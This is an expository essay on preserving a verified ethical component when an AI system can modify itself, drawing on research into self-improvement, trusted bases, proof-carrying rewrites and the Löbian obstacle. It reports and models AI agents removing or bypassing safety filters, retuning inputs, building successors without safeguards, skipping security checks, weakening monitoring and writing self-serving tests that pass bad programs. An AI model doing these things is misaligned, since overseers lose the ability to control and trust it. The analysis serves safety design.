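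Other researchers are trying to learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should build a symbolic model as it learns and keep checking its behaviour against it. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far a learned, simplified model departed from the original environment. Such measurements could eventually supply the $\epsilon$ in the formula above, but the paper is a proposal and not a finished system.

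Accurate predictions alone would not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that predictive accuracy does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. The search example gives another reason. A model that is right about 98% of plans may still be wrong about the one the planner ranks highest.

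## Protecting the component in a system that can change itself

In the failures described so far, the ethical component does not change after it is verified, and errors enter through a camera, an annotator or a planner. Many newer agents can edit files, install software and start other agents. An agent with these abilities could change the component or bypass it.

Self-modification is a serious objection to the whole method. A proof about a component applies to one program in one position within a larger system. Once the system can alter the program or its position, the proof is still true of the original program, but nobody can infer from it what the system will do.

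Suppose a care robot's component forbids it to enter a bedroom while the patient is asleep, and the robot can modify the software on its own computer. Four kinds of change would defeat the rule, and each breaks one of the six conditions of the guarantee:

| What the system does | Example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the component or its policy | Deletes the bedroom rule | The component and its policy are unchanged |
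| Routes around the component | Installs a cleaning program that commands the wheels directly | Every consequential action passes through the component |
| Changes the meaning of an input | Retunes the sleep detector so that "asleep" requires two hours without movement | Beliefs and annotations are true |
| Builds a successor without the component | Copies its cleaning software to a robot that has no ethical component | Every consequential action passes through the component |

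The retuned detector may be the hardest of these to notice, because the component and its policy would still match the verified files exactly.

All four changes are actions, so the component could in principle veto them, but only if its policy covered them and some program labelled them correctly. The aircraft's policy has no entry for actions that weaken the component.

The researchers who developed verified components openly assumed a fixed policy. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain that rule-based methods need an ethical theory that the designers choose before deployment and that stays the same in use, which makes it possible to verify the system in advance. They consider a full proof of a complete, complex system unrealistic. They also warn that hackers could attack a robot's ethics code and that users could manipulate a system that learns,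 as happened within hours to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In these cases people outside the system cause the change, but a system that modifies itself can make the same changes without an attacker.

### Why a system would weaken its own safeguards

A safeguard sometimes disappears as a side effect of trying to improve something else. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both itself and a second agent that does the tasks. Researchers contaminated the test tasks, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents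 took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

A safeguard may also get in the way of what the system is trying to achieve. A well-known argument seems at first to offer some comfort here. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. The argument has four steps:

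1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goals.
2. Changing its goals is an action that affects everything it does afterwards.
3. A future version with different goals would probably do less for the present ones.
4. The system therefore has a reason to keep its goals as they are.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), on the same subject, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them, which would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. Omohundro also lists three exceptions, in which a system might change its own goal. The system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, it might delete parts of a goal that take up too much storage, or it might adopt a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, to deter an opponent.

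If the argument is right, an agent that starts with good goals will try to keep them. But a filter that vetoes some of the agent's plans is not one of its goals. When the vetoed plans would have served those goals better, the same reasoning gives the agent a reason to remove the filter. Omohundro similarly concludes that if modifying itself would serve a system's goals, the system will treat any barrier in the operating system as a problem to solve.

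The argument applies only to systems that can predict the effects of changing themselves and choose accordingly. It doesn't apply to the low-fuel aircraft, whose BDI agent only selects from plans that programmers or a planner have supplied. Current agents built on language models may only partly fit the description. Still, the better a system plans, the less its designers can count on it to leave in place a filter that obstructs its goals.

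### When a rational agent leaves itself alone

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found cases in which it fails. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or decision rule that the agent will use at the next step. The paper calls the decision rule a policy, but it covers all the agent's behaviour and is not an ethical policy. The agent can make any modification at any time.

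Its behaviour depends on how it values the future. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent values an action at

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value, under $u_t$, of everything that follows once the new decision rule takes over. A hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with $u_{t+1}$, the utility function it will have after the change. An ignorant agent uses $u_t$ but assumes it will keep following its present decision rule whatever it modifies.

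Suppose a care robot's utility function scores 1 for each day the patient takes their tablets and 0 for every other day. Each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, so a score of 1 every day forever is worth 10 in total. The patient takes the tablets on 80% of days with the robot's help and on 30% without it. The robot can keep this utility function or replace it with one that scores every day as 1. If it replaces the function, it will stop helping from tomorrow.

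| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces its utility function |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.5 | Keeps its utility function |

For the realistic agent, replacing is worth 0.8 for today's help plus 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for all later days.

Everitt and colleagues prove general results for three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent can always act optimally by giving itself the highest possible score for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal decision rule changes itself only in ways that leave its later choices just as good by its original utility function.

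Suppose instead that the realistic robot's ethical component stops it from waking the patient at night to offer missed tablets, and that without the component the patient would take the tablets on 90% of days. Keeping the component is still worth 8. Removing it from tomorrow is worth 0.8 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.9, so the robot removes it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's initial decision rule is already the best one for its utility function, which is false for any agent whose ethical component lowers its score.

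Designers could also write the rule into the utility function, with a large penalty for waking the patient. The robot would then obey the rule with or without the component, so keeping the component and removing it would both be worth 8. But because the robot would be indifferent, a small saving in computing time would be enough reason to remove the component. Removing it would do no harm if the utility function captured the ethical policy perfectly, but the designers presumably added a separate component because they were not sure that it did.

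Another option is to penalise the removal itself. Omohundro suggests that an agent with a built-in aversion to changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed version, or add a new layer of software and modify that instead. A utility function that penalised every modification would also block useful ones, such as changes that save computing time, and Everitt and colleagues note that it may be hard to allow only those.

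Protecting goals also has a drawback, because a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. If they had entered an ethical ranking backwards, as in the printed code for the aircraft's brake failure, the agent would have a reason to keep it backwards.

The theorem also leaves out the agent's inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because its future self would then play worse chess. But the theorem does not cover whether the agent would alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. For an ethical component, the equivalent is retuning the sleep detector.

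Finally, the model assumes that the agent knows which of its actions change the agent itself, and how. An agent that does not know this will behave more like the ignorant agent, which seems to better describe the incidents with the security check and the monitoring.

### Putting the component in a trusted base

If a system's goals do not protect its ethical component, its architecture has to. Engineers can place the component in a trusted base, which is the part of a system that the rest cannot alter and on whose correctness the guarantee rests. For the care robot, the base would need at least:

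- storage for the component and its policy that other software cannot write to, which prevents editing;
- the only route to the motors and the network, which prevents bypasses;
- control over installing software and starting other agents, which prevents successors without the component.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015) that every robot's operating system should include an "ethical substrate" between the sensors and motors and all higher-level software. Every action would need the substrate's approval, and ideally so would adding, deleting or updating any module. They compare ethical software that sits above the operating system to a car's speed limiter, which many owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. Terrorists who stole a military robot with this kind of ethical control could likewise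 remove it and still use the robot.

Approving modules one at a time is not enough, as they show with a hospital robot that receives a new module for empathy. The relevant information is spread across the system:

- The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
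- The robot's general knowledge includes that meeting this need means giving the patient money, that the robot must first have money to give, and that it can get money only from legal work or from selling drugs, which is illegal.
- The robot's own rules forbid illegal acts.

Each module is consistent, so it passes a check on its own. Together, their statements oblige the robot to sell drugs and forbid it from doing so. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found the contradiction by running an automatic theorem prover on the combined set. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the set consistent.

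This check is useful for a system that installs its own software, but it depends on what each module declares. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work in any way, as long as it comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of its abilities and knowledge. A neural network with an inaccurate description could pass every check. The annotations of an open-ended planner have the same weakness.

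They had not built the full design. In the system they did build, the robot's ordinary software called the ethical reasoner only when it classified a situation as ethically charged. They acknowledge that this falls short of their requirement, since an action the software does not classify as ethically charged never reaches the reasoner. At the time, their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots.

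*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* makes a related proposal, in which a robot loses any capability for which it lacks a valid ethics module. A robot without a module for traffic rules, for example, cannot drive. If removing the component also stopped the realistic robot from helping with tablets, removal would be worth 3.5 instead of 8.9. The mechanism that disables the robot would have to be in the trusted base, or the system could remove both it and the component.

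Protecting the component at the operating-system level may not be enough either. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that AI tools now help to design and repair hardware. A repaired circuit could pass its functional tests while weakening the access controls that keep other software out of the base, and later designs could reuse that circuit. The guarantee then also depends on how engineers check the hardware.

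### Self-rewriting agents with a fixed checker

Some 2026 systems are already divided in this way, though for mathematics instead of ethics. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Between rounds, the agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and working methods, including the part that decides what to rewrite. The program that runs Lean, scores the results and manages the test problems is outside the part the agent can edit.

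The fixed program does not rely on the agent's reports of its own success. It rechecks each proof and rejects both placeholders for missing steps and commands that could substitute a different theorem. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes on a copy of the workspace. If it detects a change to a protected file, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

After 15 rounds, the best version solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in its development, compared with 12.7% for the original agent. Part of the gain came from making the problems harder as the agent improved, since the best agent from a run with a fixed set solved 32.0%. An agent can therefore improve a great deal without being able to change its checker. The results do not show how well the separation would hold against a much more capable agent with a reason to break it. Omohundro expects such an agent to work around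 barriers like isolation between processes.

Systems that can edit their own evaluator give some idea of what the separation prevents. In a study described by Pu and colleagues, an agent's skills and its evaluator developed together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures ended up passing almost all of the agent's reports.

### The base guards code, but what about its inputs?

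The Lean agent has an advantage over a care robot because its checker needs only the proof and the statement of the theorem, both of which it can read directly. The care robot's component depends on the sleep detector, and if the detector is in the robot's editable part, the system can still retune it.

Engineers can respond by moving some of the sources into the base. A pressure sensor in the bed might report directly to the component, and the robot could be unable to replace the detector until someone had measured the new version's error rate. This would keep the rest of the system from making the detector worse, though it would not make the detector accurate. It also makes the base larger, and if the detector is a neural network, a measured error rate has to replace part of the proof.

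A less demanding option is to let the editable part add violations to a plan's labels but never remove them. If the component only vetoes actions, false labels can then block good actions but cannot release bad ones. This does not work for a component that ranks plans. If the planner were biased toward landing the low-fuel aircraft on the road, it could add a false "might hit people" label to an empty field, and the component would choose the road, which is correct given the labels. A ranking component needs true labels on every option, so it needs a larger trusted base than a veto-only filter.

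### Does safe behaviour survive repeated self-improvement?

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well small programs that need permission to act stay safe when language models repeatedly rewrite them. The tasks involved session access, file limits, tool approval and user consent. In each round, a language model wrote two new versions of a program, usually so that it used fewer resources, and tests determined which version would run next. The researchers separately recorded every unauthorised action and every permitted task that a program failed to complete, so a program could not succeed by refusing everything.

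In one case, an input changes its meaning without any tampering. The original program checks permission before every protected action. An optimized version stores the answer and checks again only when an access token's version number changes. This version passes all the initial tests. Later, the service lets permission depend on a grant from someone else, who can withdraw it without changing the version number. After a withdrawal, the optimized program keeps acting without permission, while the original remains correct.

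Three language models produced 72 histories of this kind, and the researchers introduced the new dependency after four rounds. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to miss permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

What happened next depended on which programs had to pass the updated tests. These are the numbers of unsafe programs among the 72 at the end:

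| Programs that must pass the updated tests | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one that the model edits next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the one that runs | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In a further 48 histories, the researchers used search software from existing self-improving systems, which keeps an archive of programs and their scores. When the software relied on old scores, it kept an unsafe program running in 22 of the 48, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. Choosing from the same archives with current tests gave a program that passed all the main tests in all 48 histories, though 6 of these programs failed independent tests.

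Detecting a failure did not always stop an unsafe program from running, because one common rule keeps the current program when no new version passes the tests. Starting from 42 programs that had already failed, the researchers found 14 cases with two of the models in which the current program and both new versions failed. In all 14, the rule left an unsafe program running, and returning to the original program instead restored safety.

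Which program was edited also mattered. With three other models, six rounds of editing the failed program left 14 of the 42 unsafe, while editing the original left one. The advantage varied between models, and the largest remaining gap was with Qwen3 Coder.

Programs could still improve under the safety requirement. In the main study of 288 matched starting points, programs that had to pass the full tests in every round ended up fully correct and cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. This figure excludes the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only a few times.

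For an ethical component, these results suggest keeping the verified original as a fallback and checking it again whenever one of its assumptions changes. If no version passes the check, Zhang and colleagues' method pauses the program, but a robot cannot always stop safely.

The experiments did not test what happens when a program can rewrite its own checks, because the language models, permission rules and tests all stayed outside the part that changed. Passing a set of tests is also weaker evidence than a proof, as the failures on independent tests show.

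Repeated self-improvement can also be used to improve safety directly. *SIGMA* (2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, describes how a language model can generate training tasks from a written specification of good behaviour and judge its own answers. The paper reports that the improvement carries over to situations unlike those in training. This is encouraging, but a model that misreads the specification would also misjudge its answers, so evaluators outside the loop still have to confirm the result.

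Much less evidence exists about systems that revise their own improvement procedure. Pu and colleagues find that studies of these systems focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints and human control survive. They conclude that when a revised procedure selects the next version, developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one.

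## Proving that each new version keeps the property

The most direct way to keep a guarantee through many changes is to require a new proof for each one. The system may propose any rewrite, but the rewrite takes effect only after a fixed program has verified a proof that the new version still has the required property. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is much easier because the checker only has to confirm that every step follows from earlier steps by an allowed rule.

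Programs that modify themselves have long been hard to reason about this way, because a change can alter what the rest of the code means while it runs. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and large language models makes the problem worth revisiting. Requiring a proof with every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system.

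### The argument by induction

The property $P$ is the care robot's bedroom rule: the ethical component never approves entering the bedroom while it believes the patient is asleep. The component's original version is $v_0$, and its successors are $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on.

1. Version $v_0$ has $P$, because engineers proved it before deployment.
2. Whichever version is running, the system can replace it only with one that the checker has accepted, and the checker accepts only versions with a valid proof of $P$.
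3. Therefore every version that ever runs has $P$.

The checker examines each version from scratch, so the evidence for the thousandth version is as strong as the evidence for the first. This holds only if the checker, the specification and the admission rule stay fixed, so all three belong in the trusted base. A system that could edit the checker could install one that accepts everything. If it could edit the specification, it could prove the wrong property, and if it could edit the admission rule, it could skip the check.

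The induction covers only properties that each version has by itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. Each successor stays within the limit, so each passes its check, but together they can spend 200. Restoring an old version causes a similar problem if it also restores a budget that version has already spent.

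Zhu and Wang's protocol uses a ledger that the agents cannot edit. Replacing an agent retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, forking an agent divides its remaining budget, and restoring a version does not restore anything its predecessors spent. No agent can certify itself. Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold through any sequence of changes, provided that every protected action passes through the ledger's gate and nobody can rewrite the ledger's records. Their implementation gave the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 test cases. The protocol controls only what agents have authority to do, so it would not stop an agent from making a foolish payment within its budget.

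Properties with "eventually" in them can also fail across versions. Suppose every version provably calls a nurse eventually after a fall. If the system keeps replacing each version before it calls, the nurse never gets a call. The property needs a deadline, and the time since the fall has to carry over from one version to the next.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a more ambitious design, in which a program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs, and looks for a theorem of the form

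$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is})$$

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own program when it finds a proof that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof must also account for any better rewrite the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and the initial proof searcher, and assuming the axioms are consistent.

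Some improvements are easy to prove useful, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible drawbacks, but most are not. To prove that a new cleaning routine raises a care robot's expected utility, the machine would need axioms about how patients and furniture behave. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that in some environments it could never prove the value of any improvement.

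Later self-improving systems mostly replaced these proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems Zhu and Wang used to try their protocol, keeps an archive of rewritten coding agents and selects among them by their scores on programming tasks. Nobody has axioms that could prove a new prompt will make a language model write better code, but tests can show whether it does on the tasks tried. Tests do not give a guarantee, but a system can use them to check whether a rewrite is useful and still prove that it keeps the rules.

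### SEVerA

In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an agent program that calls language models or smaller neural networks. A verifier must prove that the program meets a specification for every valid input. Training starts only after this proof succeeds, and it adjusts the models to improve the agent's score on its task.

Nobody can prove what a language model will output, so each call to a model goes inside a wrapper:

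1. The wrapper asks the model for an output.
2. It checks the output against a contract, a condition that a program can evaluate.
3. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which parts failed and asks again. The experiments allowed five attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper uses a simple fallback program, which the verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

Whatever leaves the wrapper meets the contract, so engineers can retrain the model without repeating the proof. In one example, the agent has to reconstruct a curve from noisy data. The curve must not fall below $x^{0.8}$ between 0 and 1, or below $\sqrt{x}$ from 1 upwards. The program returns

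$$f(x) = a\,x^{d}, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \quad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8$$

Neural networks output $a$ and $d$, and the wrappers keep them within these ranges. Any values in these ranges satisfy the bounds, so training only has to optimize the fit. It produced $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which give a curve very close to the true one, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

An ethical component that ranks plans could use the same structure. The contract would require that no available plan is less bad than the chosen one, and the fallback would check every plan and choose the least bad.

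Banerjee and colleagues also ran their search without the constraints, which shows what the constraints contribute. In the two Dafny tasks, the agent adds annotations that help a verifier prove a given program correct but must not change the program. The customer-service tasks come from a benchmark of simulated conversations.

| Task | Success without constraints | Violations without constraints | Success with constraints | Violations with constraints | Fallback used |
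|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 0% | 21.6% |

The zeros follow from a theorem, so unlike the success rates, they do not depend on the size of the tests. The airline test apparently had 38 conversations, which would mean the constrained agent succeeded in only three more than the unconstrained one. Still, success rose in all four tasks, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to the constraints ruling out shortcuts and pushing the search towards better programs.

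The theorem assumes that the specification, the contracts of the library functions, the axioms, and the tool that translates the verified program into Python are all correct. One of the printed axioms is false. It states that for any $x \le 1$, a larger exponent never gives a larger power, but $(-1)^2$ is greater than $(-1)^1$. The curve task allows only $x \ge 0$, so the mistake probably did no harm there. But a false axiom can contradict true ones, and from a contradiction a prover can derive anything, including that an unsafe version is safe.

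### Agents that write their own tests

SEVerA's agents cannot edit their verifier. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents can edit the tests used to evaluate them. Seven language models each had ten rounds to improve programs that play Atari games, and in every round the model could change both the program and its tests. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions that the model could not see.

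Across five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on tests written by the models that produced them, yet 15 played worse than random. Qwen3.6-Plus's program for Breakout scored 0.92 on its tests and 0 in the game. This can happen without cheating. Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests that a poor one could pass. Others found a good strategy but later overwrote it, and their tests still passed.

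Allowing only changes that made the tests stricter did not solve the problem. On Breakout, four of six models did worse on average under this rule than with no protection. Guo and colleagues had more success with a hidden audit that the model could not edit. The audit compared each new program with the current one, restored the old program and tests after a clear decline, and returned only "accept" or "reject" to the model.

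The audit's independence may matter less than the paper suggests. When four models had the same number of attempts at Breakout, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the audit. A gate that also kept the old version after a rejection, but relied on the agents' own tests, reached 13.9, so most of the gain here came from being able to reject a change and keep the old version. The independent audit had a larger advantage in the main experiment, which did not equalise the number of attempts.

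Guo and colleagues also give a general limit. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a gate rejects a harmless change and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how different the available evidence looks in the two cases. If an agent's tests look the same whether a change is good or bad, $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 and the gate can do no better than guess. An outside audit helps only if it adds evidence that distinguishes the two cases, and it can be wrong as well. In one run, an accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while actual performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

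### Rice's theorem

A common objection to proving every version safe comes from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Take any program $M$, and write a program that makes the care robot stay still while it runs $M$ to the end, then enter the bedroom while the patient is asleep. This robot breaks the bedroom rule exactly when $M$ stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any robot program breaks the rule could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

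The admission rule does not need such an algorithm. It needs a checker that accepts valid proofs and refuses everything else:

| New version | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the property, and someone finds a proof | Admitted |
| Has the property, but nobody finds a proof | Refused |
| Lacks the property | Refused, because no valid proof exists |

The drawback appears in the middle row, where the system loses a good rewrite. SEVerA can also lose good programs, because its verifier counts a program as a failure if it cannot finish the proof within a time limit. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 curve-fitting problems.

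Engineers can keep the middle row small by writing code that is easy to verify. For a component with finitely many states, a model checker can in principle decide any property its language can express, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The practical limit is time, as with the Asimov robot's three tasks. Schmidhuber similarly says of the Gödel machine that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

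### Is alignment unverifiable in a system that evolves?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can certify the lasting safety of a general AI system that modifies itself. The paper treats self-modification as a function that turns one program into the next. For arbitrary programs, no algorithm can determine from a program's present safety whether the next program will also be safe, because "stays safe after the next change" is a property of the kind that Rice's theorem covers. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

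That conclusion does not follow for a system with an admission rule. The rule blocks any version without a proof, so nobody has to predict whether an arbitrary next version will be safe. The robot can still learn new behaviour, such as vacuuming and later cooking, as long as each new version comes with a proof that it keeps the bedroom rule.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that engineers can verify a single fixed system, and lists proof-carrying code among the practical safeguards. The paper calls such safeguards sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. This is fair, but the size of the sacrifice is what matters, and an impossibility theorem cannot establish it. Few developers will mind if the checker rejects one useful rewrite in a hundred, but they will be tempted to turn it off if it rejects nearly all of them. SEVerA's results are encouraging, but they come from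 narrow tasks with clear specifications.

The paper also argues that appointing a supervisor does not help, since anything able to audit a general AI must be a general AI itself and so needs its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out whether another system is safe. Checking a proof is much easier, and a small program can check proofs from a far more capable system.

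### The Löbian obstacle

In the simple scheme, the checker is outside the system. An agent that redesigned itself completely would instead have to judge its successors by its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others, in a repeating pattern they called "tiling". They found that a theorem of logic is an obstacle to the most straightforward version.

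Let $T$ be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\mathrm{Pr}(\varphi)$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$. The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash \mathrm{Pr}(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$.

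Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\mathrm{Pr}(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

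An agent that acts only if $T$ proves the action safe may try to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$.

1. The agent can prove that its successor will take an action $a$ only if $T$ proves that $a$ is safe: $\textit{does}(a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Pr}(\textit{safe}(a))$.
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove that the action really is safe: $\textit{does}(a) \rightarrow \textit{safe}(a)$.
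3. The missing step is $\mathrm{Pr}(\textit{safe}(a)) \rightarrow \textit{safe}(a)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this step only for actions that it already proves safe.

The agent cannot approve its successor on the general ground that the successor reasons soundly. It would have to examine the successor's possible actions in advance, which is often impossible if the successor is more capable. This is strange, because the agent relies on the same reasoning whenever it acts. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

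One workaround is to have each successor use a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a suitably weaker one is sound. But each generation can then prove less than the last, and an ordinary chain of this kind eventually ends.

Giving the agent more trust in itself can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. For example, an agent has to press a button at some point. It proves that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. The paper offers only partial solutions.

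Another approach uses probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

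A fixed outside checker avoids the obstacle because no version has to prove that the next version's reasoning is sound. The checker receives a proof about a specific program, for example that the bedroom rule holds in all the program's states. The proof does not assume that everything $T$ proves is true. The engineers still have to trust $T$, but they can do so from outside, as an explicit assumption.

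However, the system cannot move to a stronger logic by itself, and any error in the checker remains until people fix it. The system could perhaps install a faster checker if it proved that the new one accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. That claim only compares two programs, so Löb's theorem does not block it. The scheme also excludes successors whose safety depends on reasoning they have not yet done. These limits could be severe for an agent that redesigns all of its own reasoning, but they seem minor for an ethical component, since the component is small and people should probably decide what counts as an adequate proof.

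### If proofs become cheap

Machine-checked proofs used to require a lot of specialist work, but AI has greatly reduced it. SEVerA's agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, took about 26 seconds per program on DafnyBench. When proofs take less work, fewer good rewrites fail an admission rule only because nobody had time to prove them safe.

AI systems could also help where model checking is too slow, as with the Asimov robot's choice among five tasks. They might write a formal proof from the short argument that extends the two-task result to any number of tasks, and a checker could probably confirm the proof quickly.

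Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem still apply, however capable the prover is, and a Gödel machine would still need axioms about the world.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove, and it may make mistakes in the specification more dangerous. A system that attempts proofs for thousands of rewrites, like a planner that searches through many plans, is more likely to find one that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. For instance, a new version that never believes the patient is asleep satisfies the bedroom rule in every state, which is very easy to prove.

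The Dafny agents used a similar loophole when they changed a program to make it easier to verify. Banerjee and colleagues closed it by also requiring the program itself to stay the same. The robot's engineers could likewise require the component to believe the patient is asleep whenever the bed sensor reports it, but only if someone notices that this requirement is missing. Until then, the checker will accept the new version because its proof is valid.
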